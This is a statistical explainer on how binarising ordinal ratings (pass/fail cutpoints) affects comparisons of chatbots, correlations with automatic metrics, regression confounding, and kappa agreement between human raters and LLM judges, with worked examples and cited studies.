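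If one system's pass rate is at least as high as another's at every cutpoint, and higher at one or more, no choice of cutpoint can reverse their order. This condition is called first-order stochastic dominance. It also guarantees that the dominant system has the higher average under any coding that gives better categories higher numbers. The difference between the averages is the sum of the differences in pass rate at each cutpoint, weighted by the step between the categories on either side, and these steps are all positive. If each system has the higher pass rate at some cutpoint, the analyst can give either one the higher average by choosing a coding with a large enough step at a cutpoint where that system leads.

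Proportional odds implies dominance, because if the odds ratio is the same at every cut and above 1, the better system has a higher pass rate at every cut. Dominance is a much weaker condition, since the odds ratio could be 1.1 at one cut and 3 at another and the better system would still have the higher pass rate at both. Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, regard a single odds ratio as most meaningful when dominance holds. Without dominance, a treatment helps at some levels of the outcome and harms at others, which a single odds ratio does not show.

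Changing the cutpoint is especially likely to reverse a ranking when one system is more erratic than the other. Suppose two chatbots have normally distributed latent scores, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the steady one, and a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for the erratic one. With a cut at −1, the steady chatbot passes 84% of the time and the erratic one 79%. With a cut at 1, they pass 16% and 30% of the time. The ranking reverses at −0.4 because the erratic chatbot gives more excellent answers and also more bad ones. If all of a rater's thresholds between rating categories lie on the same side of −0.4, the same chatbot has the higher pass rate at every available cutpoint, even though neither does across the full range of latent scores.

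Checking for dominance requires only the pass rates at each cutpoint, but sampling error can make the ranking of two similar systems appear to change between cutpoints. With 100 ratings per system, A's 10-point lead over B at the cutpoint of 4 has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 ratings per system, the standard error falls to 2.2 points, and the lead is much harder to attribute to chance.

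### When the odds ratio varies along the scale

An improvement can have the same direction at every cut and still violate proportional odds. For example, a safety update might eliminate most of a chatbot's worst answers without making any of its good answers better. Its odds ratio would then be large at the lowest cut and close to 1 at the highest. Fitting the proportional odds model gives a kind of average of the effects at the different cuts, while binarising gives the effect only at the chosen cut.

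Selman and colleagues measured the consequences in simulated two-arm trials with 1,500 to 10,000 patients and three, seven or eleven outcome categories. Across 162 scenarios, they compared the proportional odds model with separate binary analyses at each cut and with partial proportional odds models, which let the odds ratio vary along the scale. One measure was coverage, the share of 95% intervals that contain the true odds ratio at a given cut. It should be close to 95%.

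When proportional odds held, the proportional odds model had the smallest errors. It did much worse in two other sets of scenarios:

- In one, the treatment's odds ratio was 0.8 at the lowest cut and rose steadily along the scale. With eleven categories, their settings imply an odds ratio of about 1.37 at the highest cut, so the treatment harmed at one end and helped at the other. The proportional odds model gave biased estimates, and with seven or eleven categories its coverage was too low. Separate binary analyses were off by less than 2%.
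- In the other, the treatment had no effect except at the highest cut. With many categories and a larger effect, the proportional odds model's coverage at that cut fell close to 0%. Separate binary analyses and the more flexible of the partial models stayed between 93.8% and 96%.

Coverage can fall so far because a large sample produces a narrow interval around the average effect, and the effect at the highest cut lies outside it. These results support binarising when the analyst wants the effect at one cut chosen beforehand. They are not evidence for discarding the other categories, since the separate binary analyses covered every cut. Selman and colleagues tested only large trials, and the imprecision of a binary analysis would matter more in smaller ones.

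Smaller samples also make it hard to tell whether proportional odds has failed. *Assessing the Proportional Odds Assumption and Its Impact* (Harrell, 2022) simulated ten trials, each with a sample size of 210 and a true odds ratio of 0.3 at all six cuts. The estimates ranged from 0.13 to 1.00. In one trial the estimated odds ratio was 0.26 at one cut and 1.00 at two others, which would suggest a strong effect at the first cut and none at the other two. An analyst who sees a chatbot improve at one cut but not at another could easily mistake sampling noise for a real difference between cuts.

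Selman and colleagues recommend plotting the odds ratio at each cut with its interval. They did this for a trial of blood-thinner doses in patients with COVID-19, using a five-point scale of breathlessness. The estimates favoured the low dose at every cut except the last, where the more flexible methods favoured the intermediate dose. The intervals were wide and overlapped, so they considered proportional odds plausible despite the apparent reversal.

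Harrell defends the proportional odds model even when its assumption fails. When the model has no other predictors, its odds ratio is almost a direct function of the Wilcoxon statistic, which compares every rating in one group with every rating in the other and counts how often each is higher. He argues that analysts who trust this statistic to show which treatment is better overall should also trust the model. For systems A and B, the model gives an odds ratio of about 2 in B's favour, consistent with B's 50% to 30% lead in the random draws. But at the cut of 4, the true odds ratio is 0.67, in A's favour.

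Harrell's defence and the simulations are compatible, because the model usually identifies the system with the generally higher ratings but can be badly wrong about the effect at a particular cut. Harrell also quotes the statistician Stephen Senn, who found it hard to see how anyone willing to accept either of two cuts through a three-point scale could object to the model's compromise between them. That seems right if both cuts are rough measures of overall quality, but a developer who has to know how many answers are unsafe has a good reason to object.

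### Choosing the cutpoint after seeing the data

If the result depends on the cut, an analyst who tries several cuts and reports the best one will too often find a difference where none exists. Medical researchers have studied this problem in detail because they often split patients into two groups by the level of a tumour marker. In the "minimum P-value" method, they try every observed level of the marker as a cutpoint, test whether survival differs between the resulting groups, and report the cut with the smallest P-value.

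Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, cites a 1994 paper he co-wrote on the dangers of choosing an "optimal" cutpoint. When a marker has no relation to survival, this method finds a "significant" difference about 40% of the time instead of the nominal 5%. A P-value of 0.002 reported with this method is equivalent to a genuine 0.05. Altman corrected two P-values from a breast cancer study that had used the method, and they rose from 0.0224 to 0.29 and from 0.0028 to 0.06.

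The method also overestimates the effect. It tends to select the cut where chance has added most to the difference, and the estimate at that cut includes this contribution. *State of the art in selection of variables and functional forms* (Sauerbrei, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes the resulting effects as strongly overestimated.

*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* shows this in real data on an aggressive brain cancer. A gene's activity had no association with survival when the researchers kept the measurements continuous. They then used an algorithm to choose the best cutpoint in each of three groups of patients. In one group, patients with high activity had 1.8 times the death rate of the others (P = 0.0041), but the P-value rose to 0.094 after correction for the search over cutpoints. In another group, the best cutpoint made high activity look protective, which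 is a strong sign that the algorithm was fitting noise.

A five-point rating has only four possible cuts, which limits the false positives that come from choosing among them. If raters use the categories equally and two chatbots are equally good, an analyst who tests all four cuts at the 5% level and reports the most significant result will find a significant difference about 15% of the time in large samples. Four independent tests would give 18.5%, but these tests overlap because most ratings fall on the same side of neighbouring cuts. If the analyst can also choose among three independent criteria, such as accuracy, tone and helpfulness, the chance of at least one significant difference rises to about 39%. Ratings on different criteria usually go up and down together, which would lower this figure, but options such as dropping the 3s would raise it again.

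Studies can be hard to compare even when researchers don't search for the cutpoint that gives the best result. Sauerbrei and colleagues mention that researchers had used nineteen different cutpoints for one breast cancer marker. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* (Altman, McShane and colleagues, 2012) cites a review of a bladder cancer marker in which the cutpoint for a positive result ranged from 1% to 75% of cells stained. Altman, McShane and colleagues ask researchers to state each cutpoint and how they chose it, particularly if they examined many options. The same information would help readers of chatbot evaluations, where one developer may count a 3 as a pass and another may require a 5. Fixing the cutpoint before collecting the ratings prevents the inflation caused by searching for one, and publishing the share of ratings in each category lets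 readers calculate the pass rate at any other cutpoint.

### Averaging the category numbers

Averaging the ratings avoids choosing a cutpoint but can produce some of the same errors. Suppose raters use the five categories equally for the old chatbot's answers to ordinary prompts, and a new version raises latent scores by 0.3 standard deviations. The average rating rises from 3.00 to 3.40. On easier prompts, where the old chatbot's latent scores are 1.5 standard deviations higher, the same improvement raises the average only from 4.59 to 4.75, because many answers already have the maximum rating of 5. The gain on ordinary prompts is therefore 2.5 times as large, even though the latent improvement is the same. A cut at 4 gives almost the same distortion, since the share of answers rated 4 or higher rises by 11.9 percentage points on ordinary prompts and 4.5 on easier ones.

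An average rating can also put two systems in the wrong order by typical latent score. A lenient rater with thresholds at −2, −1.5, −1 and −0.5 would give the steady chatbot an average of 4.44 and the erratic one 4.27, although the erratic one has the higher mean latent score. The erratic chatbot's excellent answers earn the same 5 as its good ones, while its bad answers lower its average. A strict rater with thresholds at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 would reverse the order, giving the steady chatbot 2.03 and the erratic one 2.46.

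Binarising the lenient rater's scores wouldn't correct the ranking, since the steady chatbot has the higher pass rate at all four cuts. It would also make the cause impossible to find. With a single cut, the pass rate depends only on the distance from the mean to the cut in standard deviations, so a lower mean can produce the same pass rate as a wider spread. With three or more categories and the same thresholds for both chatbots, an ordinal model can estimate the mean and the spread separately, provided the latent distribution has roughly the shape the model assumes.

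## Correlations and regressions that use a binarised rating

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Developers use correlations to check whether an automatic metric, which scores answers without a human rater, tracks human judgements of quality. Binarising the human ratings weakens this correlation. If a regression controls for the binarised ratings, another variable, such as answer length, can also seem to influence users when it has no effect.

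### Splitting the human ratings

Suppose a metric has a correlation of r with the latent scores behind the human ratings. Both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their joint distribution is normal too. An analyst then records each rating as 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, showed that r shrinks by a factor that depends only on the cutpoint. The derivation has three steps:

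- The covariance of two variables is the average product of their distances from their means. For the pass/fail variable and the latent score, it equals h, the height of the normal curve at the cutpoint.
- The pass/fail variable has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. Its correlation with the latent score is therefore h / √(p(1 − p)).
- The metric equals r times the latent score plus unrelated noise, so its correlation with the pass/fail variable is r × h / √(p(1 − p)).

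At the median, h is 0.399 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives a factor of 0.80. Its square is 2/π, the share of information that a median split keeps. Uneven splits do worse:

| Pass rate | Factor | A correlation of 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 40% or 60% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.27 | 0.13 |

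Five-point ratings also weaken correlations slightly. If raters use the five categories equally often and the analyst treats them as the numbers 1 to 5, a variable that has a correlation of 0.50 with the latent score has a correlation of 0.47 with the rating. Binarising the same ratings lowers the correlation to 0.39 with a cut between 3 and 4, or 0.35 with a cut between 4 and 5.

Smaller correlations are harder to detect. Cohen calculated that a study needs 84 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, but 133 after a median split. If the cut is one standard deviation from the mean, the study needs more than twice the original 84.

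Binarising does less harm when a developer only wants to know which of several metrics is best. If the developer compares every metric with the same binarised ratings, all the correlations shrink by the same factor and their order stays the same, though the smaller gaps are easier to mistake for noise. Comparing correlations across datasets is riskier. A metric that tracks quality equally well on two sets of answers would show a correlation of 0.40 where half the answers pass and 0.24 where 95% pass, so it would look much worse on the easier set.

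The factors assume normal distributions, so in real data the correlation can fall by more or less than they predict. Morera, Dane'el and colleagues (2023), in *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research*, gave 612 people a health literacy test scored from 0 to 9 and measured how accurately they read food labels. Test scores and accuracy had a correlation of 0.30. Splitting the test scores between 6 and 7, which put 69% of people in the low group, reduced the correlation to 0.14, whereas the formula predicts 0.23. It probably fell further than predicted because the relationship was curved. In their fitted model, accuracy rises with literacy up to a score of about 6 and then falls slightly, so the low group included both the worst label readers and some of the best.

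### Splitting both variables

The metric may also be binary, for example when an automated judge passes or fails each answer. The Pearson correlation between two binary variables is called the phi coefficient. It measures association, while percent agreement and kappa measure how closely two sets of verdicts match.

Vargha, Rudas and colleagues (1996), in *Dichotomization, Partial Correlation, and Conditional Independence*, derive phi for two median splits. If two normal variables have a correlation of r, both are above their medians with probability 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π. When r is 0.50 this comes to exactly one third, so 600 answers would on average divide as follows:

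| | Metric above median | Metric below median |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating above median | 200 | 100 |
| Human rating below median | 100 | 200 |

When both variables are split into equal halves, phi is the share of answers on which they match minus the share on which they differ, or 4/6 − 2/6 = 0.33. In general, phi is (2/π) × arcsin(r), where r is the correlation before the splits. A correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.40 when one variable is split and to 0.33 when both are.

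Cohen applied the factor of 0.80 twice, which reduces a correlation of 0.50 to 0.32. Vargha and colleagues trace this error to a 1940 textbook. They refute it by pointing out that two perfectly correlated variables still match perfectly after both are split at the median, so their correlation must stay at 1. For correlations of 0.50 or less, the error is under 0.02.

Phi also depends on whether the two pass rates match. If human raters pass 80% of answers and the metric passes 50%, phi cannot exceed 0.50, even if the metric ranks every answer exactly as the humans do. A developer could conclude that the metric fails to track quality when the problem is a badly placed cutoff.

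The tetrachoric correlation is meant to undo the loss. It is the correlation between two normal variables that would produce the observed two-by-two table. For median splits it equals sin(π × phi / 2), so a phi of 0.33 is restored to 0.50. For uneven splits, software has to find the value numerically.

This correction assumes that the underlying variables are normal, which cannot be tested from a two-by-two table. The table has three free proportions and the model has three unknowns (two cutpoints and a correlation), so the model can fit the table whether or not the variables are normal. The correction also does not restore the precision lost by binarising. With a true correlation of 0.50 and both variables split at their medians, the tetrachoric estimate needs about 2.9 times as many answers to be as precise as the ordinary correlation between the unsplit variables.

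### How length can appear to matter

Splitting a predictor can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose a developer wants to know whether users choose longer answers because they are long or because they are better. The developer has each answer's length, its quality score from human raters, and the share of users who chose it over a rival's answer. The correlations are taken from a numerical example in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002): 0.70 between quality and choice, 0.35 between length and choice, and 0.50 between quality and length.

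In this example, length correlates with choice only because it correlates with quality, which gives a correlation of 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35. A regression estimates each predictor's association with choice while holding the other constant, so it gives length a coefficient of zero.

Now suppose the developer splits quality at the median into "good" and "bad". Long answers in the good group average 0.90 standard deviations above the mean for quality, and answers of below-median length in the same group average 0.60. Users prefer the long ones because they are better, but the regression can no longer see this difference in quality and attributes the preference to length. These are the coefficients in large samples, in standard deviations:

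| Split at the median | Coefficient for quality | Coefficient for length |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Length only | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Quality only | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.52 | 0.10 |

Splitting length does not distort the estimates here, because the unsplit quality score still accounts for everything that length shares with choice. Splitting quality alone distorts them the most. Vargha and colleagues describe this asymmetry and show that splitting one predictor can inflate the other's apparent effect more than splitting both does.

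The psychologists Scott Maxwell and Harold Delaney drew attention to the problem in 1993. MacCallum and colleagues summarise their work as showing that splitting two correlated predictors can greatly raise the rate of false positives. The cause is bias rather than sampling error, so more data makes the problem worse. If the developer split quality but not length, they would find a "significant" effect of length about 39% of the time with 100 answers and about 92% of the time with 400.

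The size of the false effect depends on the cutpoint. If raters use each point on a five-point scale equally often and the developer keeps all five values, the coefficient for length is 0.05, because even five categories miss some differences in quality. A cut between 3 and 4 raises the coefficient to 0.16, and a cut between 4 and 5 raises it to 0.20.

Splitting ratings into good and bad can also create false interactions. Suppose users care a lot whether an answer is terrible or poor, but little whether it is good or excellent. Suppose also that longer answers tend to be better within both the good and the bad group, but length itself helps neither. After the split, length seems to help bad answers more than good ones, because differences in quality matter more to users within the bad group.

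### Residual confounding

Quality is a confounder in this example because it is related to both length and choice, which distorts the link between them. The distortion that remains after an imperfect adjustment is called residual confounding. It can make a bias towards long answers look larger than it is when an analysis controls for quality with a pass/fail rating.

Random assignment removes most of the danger of residual confounding. Kahan, Rushton and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of methods to adjust for continuous covariates*, explain that residual confounding can bias observational studies, but that the groups in a properly randomised trial do not differ systematically. In their simulated trials of 200 patients with a continuous outcome, every method of adjustment, including a median split, gave unbiased estimates of the treatment effect and false-positive rates between 4.7% and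 5.7%. The split mainly reduced statistical power. In models that estimate odds ratios, a poorly specified control also shrinks the estimated treatment effect towards zero.

A developer who randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot could therefore control for a binarised rating of prompt difficulty without creating a false difference between the versions, provided the rating describes the prompts as they were before the assignment. Controlling for something the chatbot version affects, such as answer quality, can bias even a randomised comparison.

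Residual confounding also arises when a variable was binary from the start, as with a yes/no question about quality. Cost, Unternaehrer and colleagues (*Checking assumptions*, 2026) simulated studies in which a two-option sex or gender question was used in place of continuous traits such as hormone levels. They report up to 80% more residual confounding, measured by the loss of explained variance.

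### Common practice and its justifications

MacCallum and colleagues surveyed 958 articles published between 1998 and 2000 in three leading psychology journals. They found that 110 of them, or 11.5%, split at least one measured variable in two, and only 22 of those gave any reason. The reasons included following earlier research, simplifying the analysis, dealing with skewed data, using clinically significant cutpoints and increasing statistical power.

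Discussions with colleagues had supplied further defences, and MacCallum and colleagues reject nearly all of them:

- Some researchers believe that a split is conservative, so that any effect that survives it must be strong. The false effect of length is a counterexample.
- Others keep a split because it raised the correlation. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.30 and 50 observations, a median split raised the sample correlation 24% of the time by luck alone. With 300 observations this happened 4% of the time.
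- Others argue that a crude measure can at least separate high from low reliably. But when 80% of the variance in a measure reflected true differences, a median split reduced this share to between 50% and 60%, depending on how they defined a true difference for a binary variable.
- The most common defence is that people really do fall into two groups. MacCallum and colleagues reply that researchers must test for such groups, and that a median split would rarely find them, since it assumes that each contains half the sample.

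They accept two exceptions. One is a variable that separate analysis has shown to contain two distinct groups with a clear dividing point. The other is a count with many identical values at one end, such as cigarettes smoked per day, where zero separates non-smokers from smokers. The number of factual errors in an answer could be a similar case if most answers contain none.

### The median-split dispute of 2015

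In 2015 the *Journal of Consumer Psychology* published a defence of median splits, two replies and a rebuttal. In the defence, *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties*, Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) argued that a median split is as good as the original variable when the predictors are uncorrelated. Their argument was meant for experiments that combine a randomly assigned treatment with one measured trait split at the median. They also wrote that many researchers think in terms of groups, and that readers find two averages easier to understand than a regression line.

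Their simulations support part of this. When two predictors were uncorrelated, splitting one left the other's average coefficient at 0.30. When the predictors were correlated at 0.50, splitting one raised the other's average coefficient from 0.20 to 0.24. Iacobucci and colleagues call such increases very small, but they averaged over predictors of very different strengths, including some unrelated to the outcome. In the length example, where quality is a strong predictor, the same correlation of 0.50 produces a false coefficient of 0.15. Their defence does not cover that example, because they advise against median splits when predictors are correlated.

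The defence also depends on the premise that lost power does little harm. Even with uncorrelated predictors, the split variable's coefficient fell from 0.30 to 0.24 in simulations by Iacobucci and colleagues. They answer that researchers can collect larger samples, and that missed effects pose no material risk to science because journals don't publish studies built on null results. That argument applies poorly to AI evaluation, where a developer may act on a null result by dropping a useful metric or by concluding that an update did no harm.

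Their advice for checking the first premise is also weak. They suggest testing whether the split variable correlates significantly with the experimental factor, and proceeding if it doesn't. With 40 participants, a correlation of 0.30 would not be significant. Random assignment is a much better reason to expect a correlation near zero.

*Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015), by McClelland, Lynch and colleagues, disputed the conceptual arguments and reported technical errors in the simulations. According to the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Beyond the median split*, Rucker, McShane and Preacher objected on grounds of statistical efficiency. In their rebuttal, *The median split* (2015), Iacobucci and colleagues maintained that splits are "perfectly acceptable" when predictors are uncorrelated. The critics' case holds even then if precision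 is worth keeping and the split offers nothing valuable in return. Neither side defends splitting correlated predictors, so the remaining disagreement is over whether simpler presentation justifies a loss of power.

Gelman suggested a compromise of three groups coded −1, 0 and 1, which still lets readers compare high with low, though he considers the continuous variable more efficient. With 27% of cases in each outer group, a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.45, instead of 0.40 with two groups. McClelland thought this was a mistake too, and warned in a response published in *Gary McClelland agrees with me* (Gelman, 2015) that grouping is a particularly bad idea when a regression contains correlated predictors. In the length example, dividing quality into three groups instead of two would reduce the false coefficient for length from 0.15 to 0.08.

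## Agreement between raters before and after binarising

Developers who want an automated judge to replace human raters usually have both rate the same answers and report how often they agree. Binarising the ratings first can raise that percentage but never lower it, because ratings that matched still match, and some that differed may now fall on the same side of the cutpoint. Measures that correct for chance agreement can rise or fall, depending on the cutpoint.

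### Percent agreement, kappa and weighted kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters put in the same category. Some of this agreement happens by chance. If two raters each pass 80% of items at random, both pass 64% and both fail 4%, so they agree on 68%. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives this calculation when discussing a panel that judged whether caesarean sections had been appropriate. Pairs of panel members agreed on 60% to 82.5% of cases, but we can't tell whether that is better than chance without knowing how often they answered "appropriate".

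Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the chance agreement, which is how often the raters would match if each used the categories as often as they did but without regard to the items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance. It also equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. This form makes the effect of merging categories easier to see.

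Kappa ignores the order of the categories, so a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not equal. With linear weights, credit falls evenly with the distance between the ratings, so on a three-category scale neighbouring categories earn half credit and opposite ends earn none. Quadratic weights give neighbours on that scale three-quarters credit. The formula is the same as for unweighted kappa, except that average credit replaces the share of matches.

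### Merging categories

Merging two categories cannot lower percent agreement. Items that both raters put in the same category still match, and disagreements between the two merged categories disappear. But merging also raises the agreement expected by chance, so kappa rises only if merging removes a larger share of the observed disagreement than of the disagreement expected by chance.

Suppose two raters grade the same answers as low, middle or high:

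| | Rater 2: low | Rater 2: middle | Rater 2: high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: low | 30% | 2% | 0% | 32% |
| Rater 1: middle | 2% | 30% | 13% | 45% |
| Rater 1: high | 0% | 13% | 10% | 23% |

They agree on 30 + 30 + 10 = 70% of answers. Rater 2 has the same totals as rater 1, so chance agreement is 0.32² + 0.45² + 0.23² = 0.358, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.358) / (1 − 0.358) = 0.53. The same steps give the figures for the two possible cuts:

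| Version of the ratings | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three categories | 70% | 36% | 0.53 |
| Low against the rest | 96% | 56% | 0.91 |
| High against the rest | 74% | 65% | 0.27 |

The raters can tell low answers from the others but hardly agree on which answers are high. They disagreed between middle and high on 26% of answers, more than the 20.7% expected by chance, and between low and middle on only 4%, compared with 28.8% expected by chance. Binarising into low versus the rest hides all the disagreements between middle and high, whereas binarising into high versus the rest keeps them and removes only those between low and middle.

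Merging two categories raises kappa if the ratio of observed to chance disagreement is higher for that pair than for the whole table, and lowers kappa if it is lower. The ratio is 0.47 for the whole table (30% observed against 64.2% expected by chance), 1.26 for middle and high, and 0.14 for low and middle. Merging middle and high therefore raises kappa, while merging low and middle lowers it.

This rule goes back to a 1986 paper by Schouten. Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, used it to prove that every table with at least three categories, trivial cases aside, has a pair of categories whose merger raises kappa and another pair whose merger lowers it. His example comes from 200 pairs of parents who each chose one of three personality types for their oldest child. The parents agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The three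 possible mergers raise agreement to 78%, 80% and 82%, but kappa becomes 0.56, 0.52 and 0.31 respectively, so the merger with the highest agreement has the lowest kappa.

On an ordinal scale, the theorem's two outcomes are not equally relevant, because the pair whose merger lowers kappa may not be neighbours. Warrens also analyses a table of 3,500 British fathers and sons in five occupational classes. Merging neighbouring classes one step at a time raises kappa from 0.18 to 0.26, 0.33 and finally 0.41. Kappa eventually falls to −0.28 when he puts classes 1, 3 and 5 in one group and 2 and 4 in the other, a grouping no analyst of ordinal data would use. Raters mostly confuse neighbouring categories, so binarising an ordinal scale usually raises kappa, although the worked table shows that it can also halve it.

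### Weighted kappa as an average over the cuts

Linear weights have a close connection with binarising. A disagreement of one step crosses one cutpoint and a disagreement of two steps crosses two, so the linear penalty simply counts the cutpoints that separate the two ratings. Warrens (2011), in *Cohen's linearly weighted kappa is a weighted average of 2x2 kappas*, builds on a theorem by Vanbelle and Albert to show that linearly weighted kappa averages the kappas at all the cuts, each weighted by 1 minus its chance agreement. For the worked table this gives

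(0.435 × 0.91 + 0.354 × 0.27) / (0.435 + 0.354) = 0.62

The direct calculation gives the same answer. Average credit is 0.70 + 0.30 / 2 = 0.85, chance credit is 0.605, and (0.85 − 0.605) / (1 − 0.605) = 0.62.

Warrens applies the result to ratings from two pathologists who sorted 118 slides into five stages, from negative to invasive cancer. From the lowest cut to the highest, the kappas are 0.78, 0.66, 0.46 and 0.66, and the weighted kappa is 0.65. The highest cut has the best percent agreement, 97.5%, but accounts for only 6% of the total weight, because one pathologist called only six slides invasive and the other only three.

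*Cohen's Kappa is a Weighted Average* (Warrens, 2011) shows that unweighted kappa is also an average. With three categories, it is the weighted average of the kappas for each category against the other two. In the worked table, these are 0.91 for low, 0.39 for middle and 0.27 for high, and their weighted average is 0.53. A single cutpoint cannot separate the middle category from both ends. That distinction is often the hardest because a rater can miss it in two directions, which helps explain why kappa tends to be lower for a full scale than after binarising.

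Quadratic weights give 0.72 for the worked table, so the choice of weights can matter as much as the choice of scale. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) uses plain kappa for binarised labels and quadratically weighted kappa for graded ones. Both choices are reasonable, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of binarising.

### How the cut changes a judge's score

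The LLMJudge challenge of 2024 shows the effect on automated judges. Rahmani, Siro and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, collected 42 sets of ratings that eight teams had produced with language models. The models rated 4,423 pairs of a search query and a text passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant), and human raters had already graded the same pairs on the same scale. Rahmani and colleagues calculated kappa for the four grades and again after binarising both sides at each of the three cuts. Five of the judges scored as follows:

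| Judge | Four grades | Pass = 1 or more | Pass = 2 or more | Pass = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| willia-umbrela1 (GPT-4o) | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| h2oloo-fewself (GPT-4o) | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| NISTRetrieval-instruct0 (Llama 3 8B) | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| prophet-setting4 (Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned) | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| llmjudge-simple1 (GPT-3.5) | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.16 |

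The lowest cut, which counts every grade above 0 as a pass, raised kappa for all 42 judges. The middle cut raised it for 40 of them, and the highest cut raised it for 22 and lowered it for 20. A team that wanted to report higher agreement could therefore do so with the same ratings by choosing the lowest cut.

The ranking of the judges also changes. A different judge ranks first in each of the four versions, although this is weak evidence by itself because the top four judges at the lowest cut are within 0.007 of one another. The reversal between the last two judges in the table is much larger. The fine-tuned model has nearly twice the kappa of GPT-3.5 at the lowest cut, but about half at the middle one. These models are old, but newer ones will show the same effect whenever their disagreements with humans cluster around particular grades.

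They often do cluster. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges rarely gave irrelevant passages the top grade but frequently called them marginally or moderately relevant. All of these passages wrongly pass at the lowest cut, but those called marginally relevant correctly fail at the middle cut, which may be why GPT-3.5 looks so much better there. The study also found that the models overrated passages more often when asked for yes/no verdicts than when their grades were binarised. Good agreement on binarised grades therefore does not show that a judge will do as well with a yes/no prompt.

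Binarising does not always raise agreement, even at a low cut. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) tested one judging method on five datasets with four-point human labels. On QRef, a set of usefulness ratings, kappa was 0.12 with all four grades, 0.08 at the lowest cut and 0.25 at the middle one. On the other four datasets, every cut raised kappa.

Comparisons across studies are harder to interpret. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites an earlier kappa of 0.64 for binary labels and others of 0.35 and 0.36 for graded labels. The binary figure comes from a different document collection, and the judging models also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the scale alone.

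Human raters show the same pattern. In *Inter-Reader Reliability of Early FDG-PET/CT Response Assessment Using the Deauville Scale*, five readers graded scans of patients with Hodgkin's lymphoma on a five-point scale. Two randomly chosen readers gave the same grade 42% of the time, and the overall kappa was 0.24. Splitting the grades between 2 and 3 raised agreement to 67% and kappa to 0.36, while splitting them between 3 and 4 raised agreement to 86% and kappa to 0.56. If a developer compared a judge's binary kappa of 0.45 with the readers' five-grade kappa, the judge would seem more reliable than the readers, even though their kappa is higher than the judge's when the grades are split between 3 and 4.

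A judge with low agreement may still be useful for ranking systems, because errors on individual answers can average out. In the LLMJudge challenge, the judge whose ranking of search systems came closest to the human ranking had a kappa of only 0.18 on the four-grade scale.

### Prevalence

Moving the cutpoint changes prevalence, which is how common a verdict is. Human raters in the LLMJudge data passed 55% of the passages at the lowest cutpoint, 27% at the middle one and 9% at the highest. At the highest cutpoint, a judge that never awards a 3 agrees with the humans on 91% of passages but has a kappa of exactly zero. NISTRetrieval-instruct0 was probably such a judge.

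Agreement and kappa can even move in opposite directions when only the cut changes. Suppose a judge's latent scores have a correlation of 0.80 with those of the human raters, both are normally distributed, and both sides pass the same share of answers:

| Pass rate | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 86% | 0.56 |
| 90% | 91% | 0.51 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.47 |

The judge is equally good in every row. Agreement rises because most answers are now easy passes. Kappa falls because the remaining disagreements are numerous compared with the few fails that the two sides could have agreed on.

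The gap between percent agreement and kappa therefore depends on the dataset. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models as judges and found that percent agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 39 points on one benchmark, MT-Bench, but by only 10 on another, RewardBench. On MT-Bench, 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the large gap to balanced labels, but the formula for kappa suggests that imbalanced labels are the cause. An agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.48 imply a chance agreement of about 71%. Two equally common labels would give a chance agreement of 50%, and 85% agreement would then mean a kappa of 0.70.

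Some researchers regard low kappas on lopsided data as a defect of kappa and use other measures. The prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at 50% for any two-category scale, so it equals twice the percent agreement minus one. In Gwet's AC1, chance agreement shrinks as one verdict becomes more common. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports both and omits kappa because its validation sets were lopsided by design.

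Both alternatives to kappa, PABAK and AC1, can be high even when a judge catches no bad answers. If humans pass 95% of answers and the judge passes all of them, PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.95. Kappa is 0, which is a more useful result if the developer wants the judge to find failures.

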